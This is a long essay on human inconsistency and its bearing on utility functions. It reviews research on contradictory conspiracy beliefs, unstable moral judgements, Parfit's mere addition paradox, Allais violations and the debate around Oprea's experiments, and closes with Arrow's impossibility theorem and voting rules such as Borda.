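Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, reported an apparently much plainer contradiction. Among 137 people asked about Princess Diana's death, those who believed more strongly that she was murdered also believed more strongly that she had faked her death. Among 102 others, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also believed more strongly that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues suggested that both theories appealed to people who thought the authorities were covering something up.

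Such a correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Suppose 80 people rate both theories about Diana 1 out of 5 (strongly disagree), and another 20 rate the murder theory 4 and the faked-death theory 2. The two ratings are perfectly correlated, though nobody thinks she faked her death.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation with 7,641 adults and 28 sets of conspiracy theories. The correlation appeared every time, but it came mostly from people who accepted the official story and so rejected both alternatives. In the first of their four studies, people who rejected the official story showed a significant positive correlation on only one topic out of eight. On Hitler's death the correlation among them was strongly negative (−0.64), so the more they believed that he had escaped to Argentina, the less they believed that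 the Russians had killed him. On average, fewer than 3% of participants endorsed both theories in a pair.

The rate can be much higher with other theories. In a survey reported in *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*, 34% of respondents said it was probably or definitely true both that China had released the virus by accident and that China had released it on purpose as a weapon. Some pairs of theories in this research are less clearly contradictory. *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* points out that the culprits blamed in different theories about Diana's death could have worked together.

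Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed eight studies, including those of van Prooijen and colleagues, with 8,590 participants in total. They treated each participant's rating of a theory as a probability, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". If two theories exclude each other, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Among people with a strong general tendency to believe in conspiracies, 58% broke this rule on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of everyone else.

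These figures probably exaggerate the problem. On a five-point scale, "agree" is converted to 75% and the midpoint to 50%, so anyone who agrees with one theory and is neutral about the other counts as incoherent. But people who choose the midpoint may only mean that they have no idea. To avoid such conversions, Miani and colleagues also asked 469 Americans for explicit probabilities, using invented events. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies were still more likely to give incoherent answers, even when the explanations involved only accidents, and even when one statement denied the other. So it seems that few people firmly believe two incompatible conspiracy theories, but a fair number give such theories probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

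### Moral judgements that change

Philosophers disagree about whether moral values can be true or false, so the argument from incompatible religions may not apply to them. But contradictory moral judgements rule out a utility function whether or not moral facts exist.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers saw pairs of moral cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. In one pair, an agent can save five people from a runaway vehicle either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. The order even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a side effect can be permissible when harming them as a means is not. In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite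 Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues being tested.

Each philosopher saw the cases in only one order, so no individual was shown to contradict themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argued in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't show how large such effects are. They showed the same people different versions of a case, and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence that some moral judgements are unreliable.

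A simpler test of consistency is to ask people the same question twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and repeated them about a week later. On average, 14% of participants switched sides on a given dilemma, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Just over half switched on at least one.

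These people do not seem to have reasoned their way to better views. When 241 of them came back for a third session, those who had switched before were more likely to switch again. Only 16% said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the cases, and this group accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. The difficulty of the dilemmas doesn't seem to explain the result either, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral views were about as unstable.

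Other researchers have asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time. That study was small, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates among 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly balanced. More than 1,400 people had started the study, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the true rates could be higher.

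Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how that person weighed the facts. The more time passed between two sessions, the more the person's two models differed. If people had only been making random errors, the time between sessions should have made no difference, as with Converse's question about power and housing. So at least some people seem to have changed how they weighed the patients' claims over a few days.

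### The mere addition paradox

Moral judgements can conflict even when people hold them steadily. The best-known example is the mere addition paradox from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three possible populations. The numbers here are illustrative, and a life with well-being above 0 is worth living.

- In A, a million people live at level 100.
- In A+, the same million people live at level 100, and another million live at level 40. The two groups have no contact.
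- In B, two million people all live at level 75.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A. It only adds people who are glad to be alive, and it makes nobody else worse off.

B seems better than A+. Both have the same number of people, but B is more equal and has a higher average, 75 instead of 70. The worse-off half gain 35 each, while the better-off half lose only 25 each.

But many people also think that A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life and B only has more people. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

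If we resolve this by accepting that B is at least as good as A, we can repeat the steps from B. We add two million people at level 30, then give everyone the same level of about 56, slightly above the average. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared level of well-being by a quarter. After 20 rounds there are about a trillion people at level 0.3, whose lives are barely worth living. If each new population is at least as good as the last, this one is at least as good as the original million at level 100. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion.

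Some philosophers accept the conclusion, arguing that we can't properly imagine such large numbers. Others say that adding people at level 40 makes the world worse, which is odd if their lives are good and nobody else is affected. Another response is to reject transitivity, which Temkin doubts. One could also say that A and B can't be precisely compared, but that means giving up the judgement that A is better, as well as completeness, which a utility function requires. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions like these. Careful thought can therefore remove the conflict only by persuading us to give up something that seems true.

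### Can it be rational to have contradictory beliefs?

Perhaps we don't always have to give up a belief when our beliefs are inconsistent. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Her beliefs can't all be true, but each of them seems reasonable.

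Suppose a writer makes 300 independent claims in a book and is 99% sure of each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. These probabilities are coherent. Her beliefs contradict each other only if we say that she believes whatever she is sufficiently sure of, because she then believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false.

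Some philosophers, including Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley, conclude that a rational person can believe each of many claims without believing that they are all true. But we often reason by combining our beliefs, and we would then need to know when this is safe. Others deny that the author has contradictory beliefs. Richard Jeffrey thought we should talk about probabilities instead of beliefs, which would remove the paradox. Hannes Leitgeb suggested in *A Way Out of the Preface Paradox?* (2014) that by publishing the book she commits herself only to the vast majority of its claims. That may be true of publishing, but she could have the same beliefs without writing a book.

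Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, defends some inconsistency on more practical grounds. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking for the fourth time has good evidence that she will fail, but she also has reason to believe that she will succeed, since success is partly up to her. A person who picks up contradictory beliefs about welding from a lecture, and will never think about welding again, would waste her time sorting them out. Johnston thinks that forcing all our beliefs to be consistent can do more harm than good, though she accepts that we often have to resolve a contradiction before deciding what to do.

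None of this helps much with the mere addition paradox. If several claims can't all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. The author can spread this doubt over 300 claims and the preface, so she can be almost certain of each. The paradox has only four claims, the three judgements about populations and the transitivity of "better than", so a coherent person must be at most 75% sure of at least one of them.

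## Are the inconsistencies errors, noise or real preferences?

Suppose Marta takes the certain $1 million in Allais's first pair of gambles and the chance of $5 million in his second. Her choices violate independence, and how we should handle that depends on why she made them. If she misread one of the gambles, we can correct that choice. If she was torn and picked more or less at random, we can ask her many times and use the option she picks most often. But if she understood both pairs and would choose the same way again, a utility function that removed the inconsistency would misrepresent her preferences.

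Economists usually avoid the question by assuming that people prefer what they choose. In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen admits that it sounds crazy to tell someone who picked apples that she prefers oranges. But when someone's choices contradict each other, they can't all reveal one coherent set of preferences.

### Four explanations

Marta may have a stable utility function and make random slips in applying it. Economists describe this with random utility models, which go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Whenever she compares two options, a random error distorts the utility of each. In a common version, the probability that she chooses A over B is

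P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If A's utility is 2 higher than B's, a person chooses A 88% of the time, but if it is only 0.2 higher, she chooses A 55% of the time. So people should contradict themselves most when the options are close in value, as they did when judging which patient should get a kidney. The option they choose most often should be the one they prefer.

Alternatively, she may find it hard to work out what an option is worth to her and use a shortcut instead. Shortcuts tend to produce errors in one direction, so the errors won't average out if she is asked again. If this is the explanation, the same errors should appear in any task that requires similar work, including tasks with a right answer.

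Slovic and Lichtenstein, who discovered preference reversals, came to think that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and then build it from whatever the question makes prominent. If so, different questions should produce different answers, and there may be no true preference for people to misreport.

Or Marta may have a stable preference that violates the axiom. Such a preference should persist after repetition, explanation and reflection. Allais thought preferences like this could be reasonable.

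These explanations can all be correct for different people, or for different choices by the same person. But they make different predictions, which experimenters have tried to test.

### Can random slips explain the Allais pattern?

Expected utility requires the same preference in both of Allais's questions, but in Kahneman and Tversky's version 82% took the safer option in the first and only 17% in the second. Suppose people sometimes choose the wrong option by mistake, but choose the one they truly prefer at least half of the time. Then at least 64% must have preferred the safer option for 82% to choose it, even if everyone else chose it by mistake half of the time. If those 64% had the same preference in the second question, at least 32% of people should have taken the safer option there. Only 17% did, so mistakes of this kind can't explain the reversal.

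Random slips better explain small violations of GARP, or why someone answers the same question differently a week later. They can't fully explain cases where most people err in the same direction.

### Risky choices without the risk

People typically value a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50, its average payoff, and a 90% chance of $25 at less than $22.50. The pattern reverses for losses. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, describes this as giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, which violates expected utility's independence axiom. Many economists have treated the pattern as a taste for or against risk.

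Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether people's inconsistent valuations of gambles depend on risk at all. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In one version, the set was a gamble: the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the other, which Oprea called a "deterministic mirror", the computer paid the average of all 100 boxes. The mirror of this set is worth exactly $22.50, so valuing it at $18 is a mistake, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

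Participants overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same pattern as the gambles, and 97% as strongly. They also gave losses more weight than gains in both versions, though this tendency was about 80% as strong with the mirrors. People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also showed more of the pattern with gambles (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for risk is a mistake people make because the boxes are hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

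Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, replied that the design had confused participants. Three quarters of them got at least one question about the payment rules wrong. Among those who made no errors, the median value given to a mirror was close to its exact worth, while the median value given to a gamble still followed prospect theory.

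On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn explained how confusion could produce answers that look like prospect theory. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will say $12.50 on average. That is too much for 10 boxes of $25 and too little for 90, so random answers on a bounded scale create a systematic pattern. Another sign of noise was that about 21% of participants gave incoherent values, such as a higher price for 10 boxes of $25 than for 90, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

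In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea argued that the median hides most of the errors. When he used averages instead, even people who had answered every question correctly still showed the pattern in their mirror values, and the correlation between mirrors and gambles was about as strong as before. He had written the questions to teach people the payment rules, and the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half as people worked through the questions. He also denied claiming that people treat mirrors and gambles identically. In July 2025 Banki and colleagues revised their comment to argue that noisy answers could also produce the correlation.

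The experiment does show that a pattern economists had attributed to risk can appear without risk. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the people who understood the task best should have valued gambles about as accurately as mirrors, and most of them didn't. Oprea's own results with students also suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. When he multiplied the stakes by five, the main pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and the extra weight on losses was 54% as strong. Simple choices between two options might settle the question, since random answers would move the results towards an even split, but the results so far conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices between mirrors as between gambles, while Data Colada cites one by George Wu in which the choices differed greatly.

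### Do people know when they are unsure?

People may know when they find an option hard to value. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how certain they were that their valuation of a gamble was right for them. The less certain people were, the less their valuations responded to the probability of winning, so they overvalued long shots and undervalued near-certainties more. Uncertain people's estimates of probabilities were also closer to the middle of the range.

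Enke, Graeber and Oprea applied a similar method to time in *Complexity and Time* (2025). They described immediate payments in a way that required people to shrink a sum repeatedly, as if discounting a delayed payment. Participants made errors that resembled impatience and present bias, even though no payment was delayed. This is another reason for caution about the present bias found in experiments with money. The finding is less relevant to the experiment in which people put off tedious work, because those people changed their own earlier plan when the day arrived.

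A person's uncertainty about what a gamble is worth to her doesn't show that it has a definite value to her. People can be unsure of something that has a right answer, such as the sum of 40 numbers, but they can also be unsure how much they would pay for a painting because they have never formed a view.

### Preferences built on the spot

Preference reversals are the main evidence for constructed preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether they could create preferences using an arbitrary number. They asked business students whether they would buy products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more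 for the keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for an expensive wine than for a cheaper one.

The effect may not be this large in general. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring effects in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012). But the original result suggests that even consistent choices may not reveal preferences that people already had. A person could pick an arbitrary starting point, answer every later question consistently with it, and pass a test such as GARP.

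One result in Oprea's data also fits this explanation. Some participants chose from a list of prices, while others stated a value directly. This difference in method shifted valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, which is troubling if we want to use them to learn what a gamble is worth to someone.

### Showing people the argument

If a violation expresses a real preference, it should persist when the person sees what she has violated. The statistician Leonard Savage tested this on himself. When Allais showed him the problem in 1952, he made the usual choices, which violated his own theory. He then imagined each option as a lottery with 100 tickets.

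| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Riskier alternative | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay Savage the same whichever option he takes, so he reasoned that they should not affect his choice. This is his sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. The two pairs are identical on the other eleven tickets, so Savage changed his second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error.

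Allais could reply that tickets 12–100 do matter. If they pay a million, someone who gambles and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed million, whereas if they pay nothing, that person was likely to win nothing anyway.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical problems of this kind, showed each person an argument against their position, and then let them choose again. Violations of the axiom were still the most common pattern afterwards.

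This was weak evidence on its own, because only 29 people took part and no money was at stake, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) point out in *Reconsidering mistakes* that a later replication supported it. There, 147 people played for real money, and about 41% violated the sure-thing principle both before and after reading an argument. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers to obey the principle, but 36% of those who read Allais's argument switched from obeying the principle to violating it in the way he had defended.

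### Do people want to obey the axioms?

Nielsen and a colleague took a less direct approach. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake as a violation that someone would not maintain once she understood both the axiom and what her choices implied. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. Two of the rules were transitivity and independence. The other four were:

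- Unchosen options: if she chooses A from A, B and C, she also chooses A when C is not available. (Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- Repetition: she makes the same choice when the same question comes up again.
- Dominance: she chooses a gamble that gives her a better chance of beating any given sum.
- Shared parts: if two gambles have a part in common, replacing it with something else in both doesn't change her choice. Allais's two pairs test this rule directly.

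The experimenters explained the rules using coloured circles to stand for unknown gambles. Participants then chose between real gambles that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each violation of a rule they had wanted to follow. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Wanted it | Of these, violated it | Violations: changed choices to fit | Violations: dropped rule | Violations: left as they were |
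|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Unchosen options | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Repetition | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Shared parts | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases people changed something but did not simply adopt either solution.)

People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 violations and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that violations are often mistakes. But people who wanted to follow a rule were no less likely to violate it than people who didn't, so endorsing a rule in the abstract poorly predicts whether someone will follow it.

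The overall figure also combines very different rates for different rules. People usually wanted to correct their choices when they had violated transitivity or had changed their minds because an option they hadn't chosen was removed. When they had violated independence, they changed their choices only about a third of the time. But people also left about half of their dominance violations alone, even though dominance was the most popular rule and hardly anyone would defend violating it. Many of them probably didn't see what was wrong, so we can't assume that a person who persists in violating independence has considered the axiom and rejected it.

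People may also have left violations unrevised because they were tired. In a version where they had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33% of violations unrevised at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

### Were they just doing what the experimenter wanted?

Participants might have changed their choices because they thought the experimenter expected it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that chooses C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. Only about one person in ten wanted such a rule, so participants weren't agreeing to everything they were offered.

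This shows that people weren't being deferential when they picked the rules, but they could still have been when they revised their choices. A more relevant comparison is therefore what they did after violating an opposite rule they had picked. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of these cases and dropped it in 35%. So on average, the real axioms had some influence beyond any effect of deference.

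That pull is hard to find for independence. In an online experiment with 500 people, participants who violated independence changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. Those who had picked the opposite rule and violated it changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate. Unless participants had a good reason to want the opposite of independence, many of these revisions must have come from confusion, deference or a wish to look consistent.

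The online participants also took a reasoning test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people revised because they had come to understand the axiom better, we would expect higher scorers to side with it more often than lower scorers.

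Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People were reliably more willing to revise towards the real rule than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the one about unchosen options. The lack of a reliable difference for repetition and shared parts may reflect a shortage of data, since there were only seven and eight violations of the opposite rules, respectively. They then ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about unchosen options, which confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. They suspect that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

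### Does changing a choice show that it was a mistake?

Even a sincere revision doesn't show that the earlier choice was wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck give the later choice more authority because the person has more information when she makes it. That is reasonable if she has noticed something she had overlooked. But the extra information includes an argument for one side, and in the larger version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, Savage's argument for his principle and Allais's argument against it each changed many people's minds. If every revision corrected a mistake, then some of these people had been wrong to violate the principle and others had been wrong to obey it.

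The argument may also have created the preference it seems to uncover. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines Savage's change of mind alongside economists' claims to identify the hidden preferences of people who break the axioms. Savage started with one preference between the second pair of gambles and reasoned his way to another. Even if he reasoned well, it doesn't follow that he had preferred the safer gamble all along. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the inconsistent choices had been the most troubling ones to make, and changed them all to fit the rule. This person may have had no firm preference in those cases and used the rule to settle on one.

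The case for correcting violations is therefore much stronger for transitivity than for independence. Most people who violate transitivity want to fix their choices when they notice, but they seldom want to change them to fit the opposite rule, and stable cycles are rare. With independence, some people are confused, some accept Savage's argument, and some still side with Allais after hearing it. Representing that last group with a function that ranks gambles by expected utility means overriding a preference they have thought about and kept.

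## Can the rankings of many people be combined into one ranking?

Suppose a town can afford only one of three projects, and three residents rank them as follows.

- Jonas: road, park, library
- Ines: park, library, road
- Marta: library, road, park

Each resident's ranking is complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent it. The obvious way to combine the rankings is to let the majority decide between each pair of projects. Jonas and Marta prefer the road to the park, Jonas and Ines prefer the park to the library, and Ines and Marta prefer the library to the road. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

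The cycle also makes the outcome depend on the order of voting. If the residents first vote between two projects and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the project.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and others looked for better voting procedures by studying them one at a time. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that any good procedure should meet, and proved that none meets them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. A finite group of people rank at least three options, with ties allowed, and an aggregation rule turns their rankings into a preference relation for the group. The conditions are:

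- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- Social ordering: the group's preference relation is always complete and transitive.
- The Pareto condition: if everyone prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
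- No dictator: there is no person such that, whenever she prefers one option to another, the group does too, whatever everyone else prefers.

Majority voting between pairs meets every condition except social ordering. If there are only two options, it meets all five.

We want an unrestricted domain because we usually have to choose a rule before we know people's rankings. Social ordering stops the result from depending on the order of the votes, and without it the group can't have a utility function. Arrow thought that nobody could reject the Pareto condition without holding a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want".

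IIA, which is unrelated to the independence axiom for gambles, concerns how a group's ranking responds to changes in people's rankings. A special election for Alaska's seat in Congress in August 2022 shows why someone might want it. The Democrat Mary Peltola ran against two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, under a rule that eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences and passes those votes on to the voters' next choices. Begich was eliminated first and Peltola won. But according to *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), Begich would have beaten either opponent in a two-way vote. So if Palin had not run and nobody had changed their mind about the other two, Begich would have won. It seems wrong that the choice between Begich and Peltola should depend on whether Palin runs.

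### Why the conditions conflict

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) proves that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. We can call the options A, B and C.

Suppose everyone ranks B either first or last. Then the group must also rank B first or last, even if people are evenly split. Otherwise, the group would rank some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other option C. Now suppose everyone moves C above A without moving B, which the rule must allow because it has an unrestricted domain. Nobody has changed their ranking of A against B, or of B against C, so by IIA the group's ranking of these pairs stays the same. By transitivity, the group still ranks A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so by the Pareto condition the group must too, which is a contradiction.

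Next, suppose everyone ranks B last. By the Pareto condition, the group ranks B last too. Now people move B from last place to first, one person at a time. Once everyone has moved B, the group must rank B first, again by the Pareto condition. So someone's move must be the first to lift B out of last place in the group's ranking, and by the previous step B must go straight to first place. Suppose Jonas, Ines and Marta move B in that order, and Ines's move is the one that lifts B.

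| | Jonas | Ines | Marta | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ines moves B | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| After Ines moves B | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Ines then puts A above B | B first | A, B, C | B last | A, B, C |

In the bottom row, Ines ranks A first, B second and C third. Jonas and Marta keep B where it was but rank A and C however they like. Everyone now ranks A against B as they did in the top row, where the group put B last, so by IIA the group prefers A to B. Everyone ranks B against C as they did in the middle row, where the group put B first, so by IIA the group prefers B to C. By transitivity, the group prefers A to C. This holds however Jonas and Marta rank A and C, and by IIA, where people rank B doesn't affect how the group ranks A against C. So whenever Ines prefers A to C, the group does too, and the same argument works with A and C swapped.

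That leaves the comparisons that involve B. If we repeat the argument with C in the role of B, we find someone who dictates the group's ranking of A against B. This must be Ines, because she alone changed the group's ranking of that pair between the top and middle rows, which she couldn't have done if someone else dictated it. Repeating the argument with A in the role of B covers B against C. Ines is therefore a dictator over every pair, and the argument is the same with more people or more options.

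### How often do majorities form cycles?

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem: any rule that has no dictator and meets the other conditions must give an intransitive result for some combination of rankings. That combination may hardly ever occur. There is no cycle at the top if one candidate would beat every other in a two-way vote. Todd and Volić found such a candidate in 536 of 538 American ranked elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all 328 Australian ones.

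Cycles sometimes happen. In a 2022 election to the school board in Oakland, California, more voters preferred Mike Hutchinson to Nick Resnick (by 299 votes), Resnick to Pecolia Manigo (by 557) and Manigo to Hutchinson (by 46). Among 22,309 online polls, only 74% had an option that beat all the others. The polls were often small, so some of the other 26% probably had ties instead of cycles. Todd and Volić's method would miss a cycle among the losing candidates, which matters if we want a complete ranking and not just a winner.

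Public elections usually offer a handful of candidates, and parties have often already selected them. We can't infer from election results how often cycles would appear if people ranked every possible policy or every way the world could be.

### Does the theorem apply to the preferences people actually have?

Arrow's theorem assumes that each person already has a coherent ranking. If Marta's ranking depends on how we word the question, we have to decide which ranking is hers before we can apply any of these rules. The difficulty the theorem describes would therefore remain even if every person's preferences were consistent.

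On the other hand, we might only want to combine the rankings that people actually have. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, we would need a new group ranking, which would not have to resemble the old one. IIA compares the group's rankings under different combinations of individual rankings, so it does not constrain the group ranking if we only care about one combination. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a similar position.

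In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single combination of rankings. They replaced IIA with the requirement that if people's preferences between A and B follow the same pattern as their preferences between C and D, the group must treat the two pairs alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this demands too much. Suppose we could give some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul would be in favour and Peter against, whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the other way round. The requirement would force us to treat both transfers alike, though most people would see a great difference between them.

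I think Little and Samuelson were right that Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a combined ranking of people's actual preferences. But many rankings satisfy the Pareto condition, so we would still need a principle for choosing among them. A principle that applies to more than one case is an aggregation rule, and we can ask which of Arrow's conditions it violates.

### Restricting people's rankings

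Majority voting works if people's rankings are similar enough in structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is three bears who share a pot of porridge.

- Papa bear: hot, warm, cold
- Mama bear: cold, warm, hot
- Baby bear: warm, hot, cold

Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is above or below that temperature. Preferences like these are called single-peaked. Two of the bears prefer warm to hot, two prefer warm to cold, and two prefer hot to cold, so the majority's ranking is warm, hot, cold.

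Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are all single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites. The three residents' rankings can't be single-peaked on any line, because each project is someone's last choice and a person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last.

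With an even number of voters, ties can still make the result intransitive. Adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking solves this by making the number of voters odd.

The method fails when people's preferences don't have this structure. Other restrictions may not help. For example, if Jonas, Ines and Marta are dividing 100 euros, it may not help to know that each cares only about their own share.

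| Division | Jonas | Ines | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Ines and Marta prefer Y to X, Jonas and Marta prefer Z to Y, and Jonas and Ines prefer X to Z. Assuming that people are selfish rules out many rankings but still allows this cycle.

Some political theorists hope that discussion will make people's preferences more nearly single-peaked, by getting them to agree on what the issue is even if they disagree about what to do. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes has this effect. It seems most likely to do so for questions with one main dimension, such as how much to spend on a park, and less likely for a choice between a park, a road and a library.

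### Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking. With four options, a first place is worth four points, a second place three, a third place two and a last place one. The group ranks the options by their total points, so the result is always complete and transitive. In the town example, each project gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, so all three tie.

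The Borda rule violates IIA. Suppose one person ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Then A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B wins. If the first person moves B to last place, B falls to 9 points and A wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A against B.

Whether this is a defect depends on why we wanted IIA. Arrow argued that we can observe people's preferences only among available options. But the political scientist Gerry Mackie pointed out that IIA also excludes information about available options. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, we could not use people's opinions of Ralph Nader under IIA when ranking George W. Bush against Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot.

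People's opinions of other options may help a group rank two options. If one voter ranks Nader between Gore and Bush and another ranks Gore and Bush next to each other, this is some evidence that the first voter cares more about the difference between them. The economist Eric Maskin (2025) weakened IIA so that the group's ranking of two options can also depend on how many others each person places between them, and used this condition to single out the Borda rule. But the number of options in between is a crude measure of how much someone cares, since it depends on which options are on the list.

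Some rules violate IIA more than others. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measured the violations in 1,070 Scottish local elections by removing each candidate in turn and checking whether the others kept their order. A score of 1 means they always did, and 0 means every removal completely reversed their order. A separate score measured how well each rule followed the majority's preference between pairs of candidates.

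In a 2022 election in Renfrewshire, the Borda rule scored 0.93 for stability, because removing each of the five candidates in turn reversed only two pairs in total. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, reversed eight pairs and scored 0.73. The Borda ranking also agreed with the majority on every pair, whereas the single transferable vote placed one candidate above another whom about 69% of voters preferred. Counting only first preferences gave the same ranking as the single transferable vote and was slightly more stable. Across all the elections, the Borda rule had the best score on both measures more often than any of the other four rules.

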